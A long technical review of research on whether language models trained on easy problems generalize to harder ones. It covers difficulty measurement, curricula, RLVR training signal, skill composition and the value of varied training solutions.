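If a model scores 50% on hard test questions with no training data, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, the ratio is 80%, because easy data raises the score by 8 points and hard data raises it by 10.

The main experiments used Llama-2-70B and four datasets covering grade-school science, high-school and college science, trivia that requires several facts, and GSM8K. One training method only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The others used 160 examples to fit a simple classifier on top of the model or adjust a small set of added parameters. The ratio was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the training questions were very much easier than the test questions. With examples in the prompt, eighth-grade science recovered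 74% of the gap on college science questions and third-grade science recovered 57%.

A handful of third-grade questions can't teach a model college science. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pre-training. They also couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions. In either case, the high ratios show that easy examples are good at eliciting an existing ability, not that they build a new one.

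In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared models that write solutions (generators) with models that judge them (evaluators). They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the easy problems, a generator with 34 billion parameters scored 32.2% on a test covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% after SFT on every level.

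The evaluators, also trained only on easy problems, scored each step of a solution. The generator produced many solutions to each test problem, and each solution's vote for its final answer was weighted by the evaluator's score. This beat an ordinary majority vote, especially on hard problems, so evaluators carried over better than generators. The same happened in programming, where an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. Of its picks, 10.7% were fully correct, compared with 3.3% for a single sampled program.

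This kind of transfer is limited because an evaluator can only pick a correct solution if the generator has written one. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore also used evaluators to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Their best 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on the full test, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of 262.

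### Ten bands of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings and coarse splits had made transfer look better than it was. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ, and finds the values that best explain who answered what correctly. Here the test-takers were language models, and the chance of a correct answer was

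P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit more able has a 73% chance. Because difficulty is the only number assigned to each question, ranking the questions by difficulty is essentially the same as ranking them by how many models answered them correctly.

The answers came from a public leaderboard, so the researchers did not have to rerun thousands of models. Repeating the estimate with a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimate, also did worse on the questions ranked as harder. The researchers then divided each of six datasets into ten equal bands.

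| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
| MATH | Competition problems, level 5 only | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
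| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

They applied SFT to seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using one band at a time. They then tested each resulting model on the other nine bands and measured how much its accuracy had changed from before SFT.

Gains were largest in the difficulty bands next to the training band and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest band improved on the neighbouring easy bands, but the gains faded quickly from the middle of the range upwards. Transfer from hard to easy was no better, and training on the hardest BBH questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones. Accuracy on ARC hardly changed in either direction. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and almost absent for the Llama models. Accuracy often fell below its starting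 level in bands far from the training band.

### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how difficulty is measured. If human ratings barely track difficulty for models, a "hard" test set chosen by school grade contains many questions that models find easy, and good results on it don't show much about transfer to questions that models find hard. Ten bands also allow much larger gaps in difficulty than a split into easy and hard. This is a good explanation of part of the disagreement, and it fits the decline that Hase and colleagues saw between eighth-grade and third-grade examples.

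The two studies also report different quantities. If a model's score rises from 50% to 53% after training on easy data, and would have risen to 54% after training on hard data, one study would report that it recovered 75% of the gap and the other that it gained 3 points. Both are correct, but the first sounds like strong transfer and the second like almost none.

The training itself probably also matters. Ten examples in a prompt leave the model's parameters unchanged, whereas Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter over five passes through a band, and some bands had only 76 questions. They excluded two other datasets from the main results because the models learned nothing measurable from fewer than 55 questions per band, and 76 isn't much more than that. The sample answers for ARC and BBH are single letters or words, so training on them would not give the model any steps to reuse.

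A complete absence of transfer would leave accuracy unchanged, so the falls below the starting level mean that the training did damage. On MATH, SFT on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, and the researchers had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by models. The study therefore shows convincingly that SFT on a narrow band of difficulty is a poor way to improve across the whole range, but it is weaker evidence on whether skills learned on easy problems can carry over under better training.

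### Does the order of training matter?

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) provides one such case, using artificial problems in which the number of reasoning steps is known exactly. In one set of word problems, each step uses the result of the step before. The models trained on problems with one to five steps and were tested on problems with six to eighteen. After group-relative RLVR, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 44% to 87% on problems with at least eleven steps. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 16% to 87% on six-step problems and from 3% to 27% on those with eleven or more. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since training also rewarded the required answer format, but the models still showed substantial transfer to problems more than twice as long as any in training.

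The study tested whether presenting training problems from easy to hard, known as a curriculum, improves results, and found that it didn't. With the total amount of training fixed, the larger model scored 87% with either the curriculum or random order, while the smaller one scored 28% with the curriculum and 27% with random order. The other schedules, including hard to easy, made no consistent difference either. The type of training mattered more. SFT on written solutions sometimes made models worse on the longer problems, which fits the results of Kordi and colleagues.

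The choice of problems can matter even if their order doesn't. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each run used 3,036 programming problems of a single difficulty level. Easy problems produced the fastest early progress, but the model trained on medium problems did better on the medium and hard parts of a separate test. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to simple problems. Training on hard problems was slow because successful attempts were rare, as expected from the formula for mixed groups. The researchers based the difficulty labels on a different model's success rate, so the labels may not match how hard the problems were for the model being trained.

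They also built 1,012 chains, each with an easy and a medium problem derived from the same hard one. In one chain, the easy problem asks for the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one asks for the smallest sector that contains every bearing in a list, and the hard one asks for such a sector at every point of a network. The model solved more of the medium and hard training problems when trained on chains than when trained on unrelated problems of matching difficulty, but the advantage on separate tests was marginal.

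Training on medium problems first and easier ones later gave more balanced results than the usual easy-to-hard order, but progress on medium and hard test problems still stalled once training shifted to the easier ones. Easy problems can therefore displace more useful training, at least when the model keeps solving them with methods it has already learned.

Cai and colleagues report a more favourable result for a curriculum that does more than order the problems. In each of three rounds, they find problems near the limit of what a model can solve in 256 attempts. They train the model with SFT on a teacher model's written solutions to about 20 of these, then with RLVR on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

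Before training, 538 problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each problem separately for each model. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others they had solved before, so the total fell by 188, to 350. The net figure is fairer because a problem with a very low solve rate can move in or out of the solved group by chance. Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, perhaps because a length limit cut its answers short. If so, the model could already solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

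Ordinary RLVR had neither the teacher's solutions nor the adjusted range of problems, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped, and it doesn't contradict the finding that the order of problems alone makes no difference. The teacher's solutions are a plausible cause, since they can turn a group of attempts that would all have failed into one where some are correct and some are incorrect.

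### Small steps in difficulty

If skills carry over mainly to slightly harder problems, a model might still reach much harder ones in many small steps. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, using very small models (14 million parameters) trained from scratch. They describe the main result as going from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, but the version they report in most detail started from two million sums with up to 16 digits.

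The model then answered 50,000 17-digit sums, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. After more training, the model answered 18-digit sums, and so on. It reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy and without any more correct answers from outside. The researchers wrote each number backwards, so 65 + 17 = 82 became 56 + 71 = 28, which let the model write the units first and work out each carry before it needed it.

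The method worked for addition because a model trained on sums of up to n digits was already accurate enough at n + 1 digits to learn from its own answers. In multiplication and maze-solving, errors in one round became training data for the next and accumulated until the process failed. Two simple filters prevented this by discarding answers of suspicious length and keeping only those on which several models agreed. Raising the difficulty too quickly also made the process fail.

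A large gap between easy and hard problems may therefore be less of a barrier than Kordi and colleagues' results suggest, provided that there are problems at every level in between. But the harder versions of all these tasks only need more of the same steps. Adding 100-digit numbers takes no ideas beyond those needed to add 10-digit numbers, and a second way of adding wouldn't help the model.

### Where variety enters

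Easy problems can clearly help with harder ones that need more of the same work. None of these studies tests whether it matters how many ways a model can solve the easy ones, but several vary something else. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the question. One of its two tasks is a card game very similar to Countdown, in which the model combines four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each count as 10.

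The researchers changed whether the training prompts varied, with face cards taking different values between examples, and whether the answers came with written reasoning. The table shows the share of puzzles that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after each kind of training. The last row is for RLVR after a short stage of SFT on written reasoning.

| Training | Same kind of puzzle | Face cards worth 7 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
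|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 61% | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 70% | 3% | 1% |
| Written reasoning, fixed prompt | 95% | 90% | 80% | 26% |
| Written reasoning, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 84% | 29% |
| RLVR | 93% | 87% | 69% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the card values instead of assuming them, but barely helped with puzzles that had larger numbers or a fifth card. Written reasoning helped with both. Results were similar but less consistent in the other task, Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. When a second box was added, the Qwen model solved 35% of puzzles after answer-only training, 33% with varied prompts and 57% with written reasoning. On a larger grid with one box, however, it solved fewer puzzles with written reasoning alone (53%) than with answers alone (64%).

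The kind of variety matters. Changing the face cards' values varies the question but not the method, and the benefit carried over to new card values but not to harder puzzles. The written reasoning may also have added variety, because Lin and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per puzzle from a stronger model and kept all the correct ones, so a single puzzle could have many worked solutions. The visible steps are the more likely reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the number of solutions.

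Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 20,000 problems that all asked for a program with training on 5,000 problems from each of four types, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that makes it fail. The mixed set led to better results on mathematics, which was absent from training, and to higher pass@10 on programming. This is evidence for variety across problems, which could benefit a model even if it solved each problem in only one way.

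*OMEGA* deliberately kept variety low. Each template is meant to teach a single well-defined strategy, so that the source of any transfer is known. The models that did poorly on problems needing a new idea had therefore practised only one method. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that models may need to see diverse strategies earlier in training to do better on such problems, but they didn't test this.

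## The argument that varied solutions to easy problems teach skills for hard ones

The case for variety is that a second way of solving an easy problem may contain a skill that a harder problem needs. The argument has four premises:

1. Easy problems have solutions that use different skills.
2. Practising a solution makes its skills available on other problems.
3. Many hard problems yield to combinations of those skills.
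4. Training can find and strengthen a skill that the model still uses occasionally, but not one that it never uses.

Without premise 4, there would be little reason to keep several solutions. If a model could recover an abandoned method whenever a hard problem required it, settling on one solution to each easy problem would do no harm.

### A worked example with two methods

Suppose two methods, A and B, each solve an easy problem in one step. Model 1 uses A 98% of the time and B 2%, while Model 2 uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Both models have 100% accuracy on the problem.

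A harder problem takes four steps and needs A, B, A, B in that order. To calculate the chance of success, assume that:

- a model carries out whichever method it picks without error;
- no other sequence solves the problem;
- the model picks afresh at each step, with the same probabilities as on the easy problem.

Model 1 then succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.00038, and Model 2 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.058. If the hard problem needs A four times instead, Model 1 does far better. The table also includes Model 3, which picks the right method for each step with probability 0.99.

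| | A, B, A, B: one attempt | A, B, A, B: pass@64 | A, A, A, A: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (A 98%) | 0.038% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Model 2 (A 60%) | 5.8% | 98% | 13% |
| Model 3 (chooses by context) | 96% | about 100% | 96% |

Model 3 beats the other two on both problems, and its solutions don't need to vary. It could solve the easy problem with A every time, as long as it switches to B when a step requires B. Model 2 can't get much better just by changing how often it uses A and B. For a problem that requires A, B, A, B, the best fixed mixture is half and half, which succeeds 6.25% of the time. To improve further, Model 2 has to learn which steps require B.

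RLVR can teach that, but only from successful attempts. In groups of eight attempts at A, B, A, B, at least one attempt succeeds in 38% of Model 2's groups and about 0.3% of Model 1's. Variety may therefore matter more during training than in the finished model.

The least realistic assumption is that a model chooses its method without regard to the problem. A real model reads the problem first, so it might use B on a hard problem that calls for it even if it never uses B on the easy one. For example, in the tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol used more routes once the prompt stopped giving guidance on the order of operations. A model that shows little variety on easy problems therefore hasn't necessarily lost the other methods.

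### Equal accuracy, unequal signal

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Two models with the same average accuracy of 50% can have very different shares of mixed groups. With groups of eight, a model that solves every problem half the time gets a mixed group 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 99.2% of the time, so it can learn from almost every group. A model that solves half the problems 99.9% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time gets a mixed group only 1 − 0.999⁸ − 0.001⁸ = 0.8% of the time on either kind of problem, so it can learn from almost none.

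This is why, as Zhang and colleagues point out, mean accuracy doesn't show how much a model can learn from RLVR.

But more mixed groups are not always a good sign. On the problem that needs A four times, 67% of Model 2's groups are mixed, compared with 48% of Model 1's, because Model 2 is much worse at it. Some of Model 2's extra training signal goes into relearning something Model 1 can already do.

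Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, derive a similar condition for a single step within a solution. Suppose a model takes a certain step in a share s of its attempts, and its success rate is higher by Δ when it does. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to s(1 − s)Δ. If the model never takes the step, this amount is zero, however useful the step would have been. For method B, s(1 − s) is 0.02 in Model 1 and 0.24 in Model 2. The derivation is the best theoretical support for the premise that RLVR can strengthen only what a model still does occasionally.

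### Do easy problems offer different skills?

Some easy problems clearly have solutions that use different methods. One solution to the constant-term problem expands all the brackets, while another looks only at the constants. The difference is less obvious in Countdown. The solution 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 uses the numbers one at a time, while 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) makes 28 and 4 separately and then combines them. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the second solution splits the puzzle into two smaller ones, which could be useful with six numbers.

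Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, analysed Countdown solutions by treating each part of an expression as a reusable skill. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and use bracket arrangements they had not practised. They learned balanced arrangements, such as two pairs combined at the end, before long chains. They remained unreliable on some chains, particularly those that nest to the right, such as 5 − (4 ÷ (9 − 7)). The shape of a solution therefore affects how hard it is to learn, even when the number of operations is the same.

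The main objection is that models may rarely produce the different solutions that exist. For more than half of the problems that Ju and colleagues examined, all the sampled solutions to a given problem followed the same strategy. The solutions to an easy problem may also differ only in ways that don't matter for harder problems. The premise is true of some easy problems, but we can't assume it is true of a whole training set.

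Research on teaching offers a partial parallel. Rittle-Johnson and Star (2007), in *Does Comparing Solution Methods Facilitate Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge?*, randomly assigned 70 seventh-grade pupils either to compare different methods of solving equations side by side or to study the same methods one at a time. The pupils who compared methods improved more at solving equations and in flexibility, and made similar gains in understanding the concepts. Both groups saw several methods, so the benefit came from comparing them rather than from seeing more of them. A language model's training doesn't usually include this kind of comparison. In SFT each solution is a separate example, and RLVR compares attempts only by their rewards.

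### Do separately practised skills combine?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with an artificial task. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned all the functions through SFT. It was then trained with RLVR on either single functions or pairs, where the output of one function is the input of the other. The test problems used functions that the model had learned in SFT but had not seen in RLVR.

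RLVR on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and was near zero on longer chains. RLVR on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. With SFT on the model's own correct solutions to pairs, accuracy on chains of three never passed 2.6%.

The errors changed too. On chains of three functions, the model trained on single functions failed mostly by ignoring part of the chain or misreading its structure. After RLVR on pairs, it no longer ignored any part, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

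The ability to combine skills carried over to another task, Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills through SFT solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RLVR on string functions, with no Countdown puzzles, raised this to about 20% when the training used only single functions and to 35% when it included pairs of functions. The same string training did not help without the basic Countdown skills. This is some of the best evidence that a skill practiced on one kind of problem can be used on another, but the skill that carried over was combining steps, not any particular method.

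Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern with 24 of these functions and ten rules for passing earlier results to later steps. They started from a model that had learned combinations three functions deep through SFT and tested it on new combinations four deep. It scored 4.8% before RLVR, 14.8% after RLVR on separate functions and rules, and 42.6% after RLVR on combinations three deep. They also tried removing a third of the functions from the RLVR data. Putting these functions back as isolated exercises did little to improve accuracy on deeper combinations, but putting back combinations that used them restored much of what was lost.

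*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on separate practice. Its tasks involve operations on stored data. A single-step task might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might start with that result, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3].

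Training a small Qwen model on single steps with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced only marginal gains when the model had to repeat one operation many times, and gains close to zero when it had to alternate insertions with deletions. When it had to work out several results and then merge them, its accuracy fell almost to zero as the problems grew. RLVR on combined tasks improved performance on both combined tasks and single steps. The same pattern appeared in a small test with models that called software tools.

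He and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain this. If a model gets a share ε of single-step tasks wrong, its failure rate on a combined task is at most C × ε. C depends on how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in the combined task, and is at least the number of steps. For ten steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 10% with ideal coverage. If some situations are five times rarer in the single-step training than in the combined task, the bound rises to 50%. In merging tasks, some situations never arise in single-step training, so even perfect single-step accuracy does not guarantee any level of accuracy on the combined task.

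Separate practice sometimes works better. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems with controlled difficulty. Some of these problems require programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After RLVR on six basic kinds of bouncing-ball problem, including a moving box, gravity and several balls, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before training. The researchers suggest that such features combine easily because each can be a separate part of the program. The computer also carries out the long calculation, so the model's errors don't build up from step to step as they do when it tracks a list itself.

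These results matter for variety because solving a one-step problem sometimes with skill A and sometimes with skill B practises each skill separately. A model could become excellent at both and still fail a problem that requires A, B, A and B in sequence. Easy problems with two or three steps are more promising because different solutions to them can practise different combinations of skills. The experiments support this idea only indirectly. A chain of string functions has to run in a fixed order, so Yuan, Kong and their colleagues varied which skills a problem combined, not how many ways the model could solve it.

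### Starting from zero successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a small Qwen model on star-shaped networks, in which several arms lead out from a centre. The model reads a list of links and has to give the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. It never succeeded on networks with ten arms of ten points each.

Ordinary RLVR failed on this task, as the mixed-group formula predicts. Two methods that score individual steps also failed, as did one that encourages varied attempts so that at least one might succeed. All four methods worked on networks with three arms of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. Training with the method that encourages variety was unstable and often left the model repeating the same characters, so its failure isn't strong evidence against variety. The failure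 does show that encouraging variety may not be enough when the model has no correct attempts to build on.

When half of the training networks had five arms of five points, ordinary RLVR was enough to teach the model to solve the ten-arm networks too. A model trained only on the five-arm networks already solved about 65% of the ten-arm ones.

Two other kinds of easy network didn't help. With two arms of five points, the model learned to check two arms and then answer. With five arms of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and never practised backing out of a wrong arm. These shortcuts solve the easy networks but not the hard ones. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three kinds of easy network with the hard ones, the model learned to solve them all, so the shortcuts didn't stop it from learning a proper search when other problems in the mixture required one.

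On easy problems, a shortcut earns the same reward as a general method. Variety might help, because a model that solves two-arm networks with both a shortcut and a general search still has the search when it meets a ten-arm network. But the reward for two-arm networks doesn't favour that search, and a second shortcut would count equally as variety. Prakash and Buvanesh's study can't settle whether variety helps, because each network has only one correct path and they changed the problems instead of the number of ways to solve each one.

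Another way to train a model on problems it never solves is to give partial credit. Sun, Cao and colleagues did this with Manufactoria, a part of DELTA adapted from a 2010 computer game. The model writes a program, in a language invented for the benchmark, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RLVR made no progress.

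The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution.

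Practice on related puzzles also worked, but only when the relation was close. After basic training, one model trained on recognising repeating patterns in the tape, and another trained on reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two tasks were about equally difficult, but the first model went on to master the target puzzles while the second made little progress. An easy problem of the right difficulty therefore wasn't enough unless it also involved the same kind of work as the target puzzles.

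Training on worked solutions is a third way to start. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on them. SFT on combined solutions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget of the direct run. Similarly, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to solve chains of algebra problems only if the SFT data had included some two-part chains, and that knowing how to solve the individual parts was not enough.

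*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without seeing any combined solutions. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs of functions, which their model could probably solve occasionally, whereas *Select and Improve* began with chains of three to five parts.

The premise that RLVR can't teach a skill the model never uses therefore holds when the reward is all or nothing and the problems stay the same. Easier problems, partial credit or worked solutions can each help the model learn such a skill. Even a model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem may have a small chance of solving it. Losing a method makes it harder to relearn, but not impossible, so the case for keeping variety depends partly on whether these other ways of training are available.

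### New problems or new solutions?

In the worked example, Model 1 could learn B by practising on a new easy problem that only B solves, without finding a second solution to the old one. It would succeed on 2% of its attempts, so about 15% of groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 0.3% on the four-step problem. Training on the new problem would also penalise A, so the model would learn when to use B as well as how. It wouldn't learn when to use B from a second solution to a problem that A already solves.

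*Composition-RL* (2026) describes making new problems by joining existing ones, so that the answer to one supplies a value for the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after training on joined pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Scores on standard tests improved too.

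That comparison weakens one practical argument for varied solutions. If developers can easily make harder problems by joining old ones, a shortage of new problems gives them less reason to look for more solutions to the ones they have. But the comparison doesn't prove that new problems are more useful than new solutions, because none of the runs spent the same effort on extra solutions to the original problems.

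### Ideas that easy problems don't teach

Some hard problems need more than a new combination of familiar skills. In *DELTA*, some bouncing-ball problems start the ball in a special position that makes it repeat the same path forever. The trained model could combine the ordinary features well, but its success rate on these problems remained near zero. Even after RLVR on combined tasks, the models in He and colleagues' study improved only modestly on tasks that needed skills absent from training. Results were also near zero on the problems in *OMEGA* that need a new strategy.

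Varied solutions to easy problems can help with such cases only if one of the solutions contains the missing idea, which sometimes happens. In the letter-counting example from Sun, Hu and colleagues, subtracting the exceptions from all possible words also solves the training problem, where the letters are three c's, two a's and two t's. There are 3⁵ = 243 five-letter words in c, a and t. Of these, 11 have too many c's, 51 have too many a's and 51 have too many t's, which leaves 130.

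On the training problem, though, subtracting takes more work than counting the 130 words directly, so a model is unlikely to produce that solution by itself. Rewarding correct answers wouldn't favor subtraction either. To get the benefit, a developer would probably have to supply the second solution or reward the model specifically for finding it.

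## Evidence from training on several solutions to the same problem

The simplest way to test the argument is to add more correct solutions to each training problem and see whether the model improves. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (not the group that tested string functions) did this in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) and found that adding distinct correct solutions raised accuracy after SFT. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the extra solutions were also extra data. A model trained on four solutions to each of 1,000 problems sees 4,000 examples, and it might have improved just as much from 4,000 examples of any kind.

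A fair test fixes the number of training examples. With 300 examples, one can compare training on three solutions to each of 100 problems with training on one solution to each of 300. This shows which is the better use of 300 examples, but the model that gets more solutions per problem also sees fewer problems. To isolate the effect of variety, one has to keep the problems the same and change only how much their solutions differ.

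### Selecting varied solutions from one pool

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Their main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators, each with adjustable difficulty and an automatic checker. They gathered correct solutions to puzzles from 64 generators and picked two training sets of 50,000 solutions each. They compared solutions using the fingerprints described earlier, which record the kinds of steps in a solution and their order.

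To build the varied set, a program sorts the fingerprints into clusters and picks 50,000 solutions in total, drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, it starts with the solution nearest the cluster's average, then repeatedly adds the one whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is farthest away. The similar set is the 50,000 solutions nearest the average of the whole pool.

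Suppose a cluster has four solutions and each fingerprint is a single number: 0, 1, 2 and 10. The average is 3.25. To pick three solutions for the varied set, the program starts with 2 and adds 10, the farthest from it. It then adds 0, which is 2 away from the nearest solution already chosen, while 1 is only 1 away. Picking the three nearest the average would instead give 2, 1 and 0. Selecting for variety therefore favours unusual solutions, whether they contain a new idea or just have an odd layout.

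Each set was used for SFT on the same 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo3-7B, followed by the same RLVR. Puzzle difficulty ranged from 1 to 5 in SFT, and went up to 10 in RLVR and 15 in the test. Of the 5,682 test puzzles, 4,745 came from 321 generators used in RLVR but not in SFT.

On those 4,745 puzzles, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher for the model trained on varied solutions. Across the whole test, this model solved 1,133 puzzles within eight attempts that the other model missed. It missed only 53 of the puzzles that the other model solved, and solved the remaining 95.67%. These figures imply that it solved nearly twice as many puzzles in total, about 2,300 (41% of the test) compared with about 1,220 (22%).

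The results at difficulty 11 to 15 are the most relevant to solving harder problems, because neither training stage included puzzles that difficult. The model trained on varied solutions led there too, but its lead was largest on the easiest puzzles. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' expectation that the lead will be largest near the limit of what a model can solve reliably, because a model that solves only 41% of the test in eight attempts probably finds many of the easy puzzles difficult. In a separate pair of Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on 200,000 solutions, the model trained on varied solutions led at all 15 levels, by 3.4 to 10.4 points of coverage over 32 or 64 attempts, and its lead peaked at intermediate difficulty.

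These harder puzzles come from the same generators as the easier ones, so most of them probably need more of the same work. A test on the mathematics benchmark OMEGA comes closer to measuring whether models can handle new combinations and new ideas. OLMo3-7B reached a pass@64 of 45.4% after SFT on varied solutions and 39.4% after SFT on similar solutions. But 4,070 of the 4,670 RLVR problems came from the same out-of-distribution splits as the test problems, so both models had already trained on those kinds of problem.

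The gap was larger in Sokoban, where a solution is a sequence of moves that a program can replay. Given 64 attempts at each of 500 new boards, the model trained on varied solutions solved 53.6% of them and the other model solved 31.4%.

In most of these experiments, the pool of solutions came from several models. Models differ in skill and style, so a varied set could have advantages besides its variety. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a pool written by one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They picked varied and similar sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions and tested the trained models on ten sets of competition mathematics. The varied sets raised mean pass@8 by 3.39 to 6.17 points. This gain is smaller than the one on puzzles, but it is harder to attribute to differences in skill or style.

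### What else differed between the two sets

The program selected solutions from the whole pool, not problem by problem, so the two sets could contain different problems. In one pair of 50,000-solution sets, 10,482 puzzles had two or more solutions in the similar set, compared with 5,910 in the varied set. The varied set may therefore have covered more puzzles, or more kinds of puzzle, since the program had no quota for each generator. Either could explain part of the gain. This is the most serious limit on what the result shows about solving one problem in several ways, because some of the gain may come from variety across problems.

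Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty. They used leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write at least ten distinct correct solutions to each question. They then built one training set from the most varied subset of each question's solutions and another from the least varied, so both sets covered the same questions. They report that using solution divergence, their measure of variety, consistently improved success rates in mathematics, programming and maze-solving. Of these studies, theirs best isolates the effect of variety, although a more varied subset may also include solutions from more models. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, so the study doesn't show whether variety helps with harder ones.

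In five of six comparisons, the same researchers found that existing models with more varied solutions tended to solve more problems. Part of this correlation comes from how they measured variety. When a model produced too few correct solutions to a problem, the researchers repeated some at random to fill the gap, and the distance between two copies of a solution is zero. A weak model could therefore score low on variety just because it produced few correct solutions.

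The similar set in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues was also deliberately narrow, so the gap between the two models combines any benefit from variety with any harm from unusual uniformity. The share of mixed groups gives a rough idea of how these two effects compare. Before this SFT, 33 of 64 mathematics problems (51.6%) gave the model a mixed group, compared with 35 (54.7%) after SFT on varied solutions and 30 (46.9%) after SFT on similar ones. If anything, the similar set did more harm than the varied set did good, though chance could easily produce differences of two or three problems.

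Each of these comparisons also rests on one training run per set. Luck in sampling the answers can't explain a split as lopsided as 1,133 to 53, but the split doesn't show how much two runs on the same data would differ. Still, the varied set led in almost every comparison, across several models and kinds of task, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect. In one of the few exceptions, where the solutions came from one public collection, the similar set led on Enigmata, another collection of puzzles, by 6.00% to 1.75% at four attempts.

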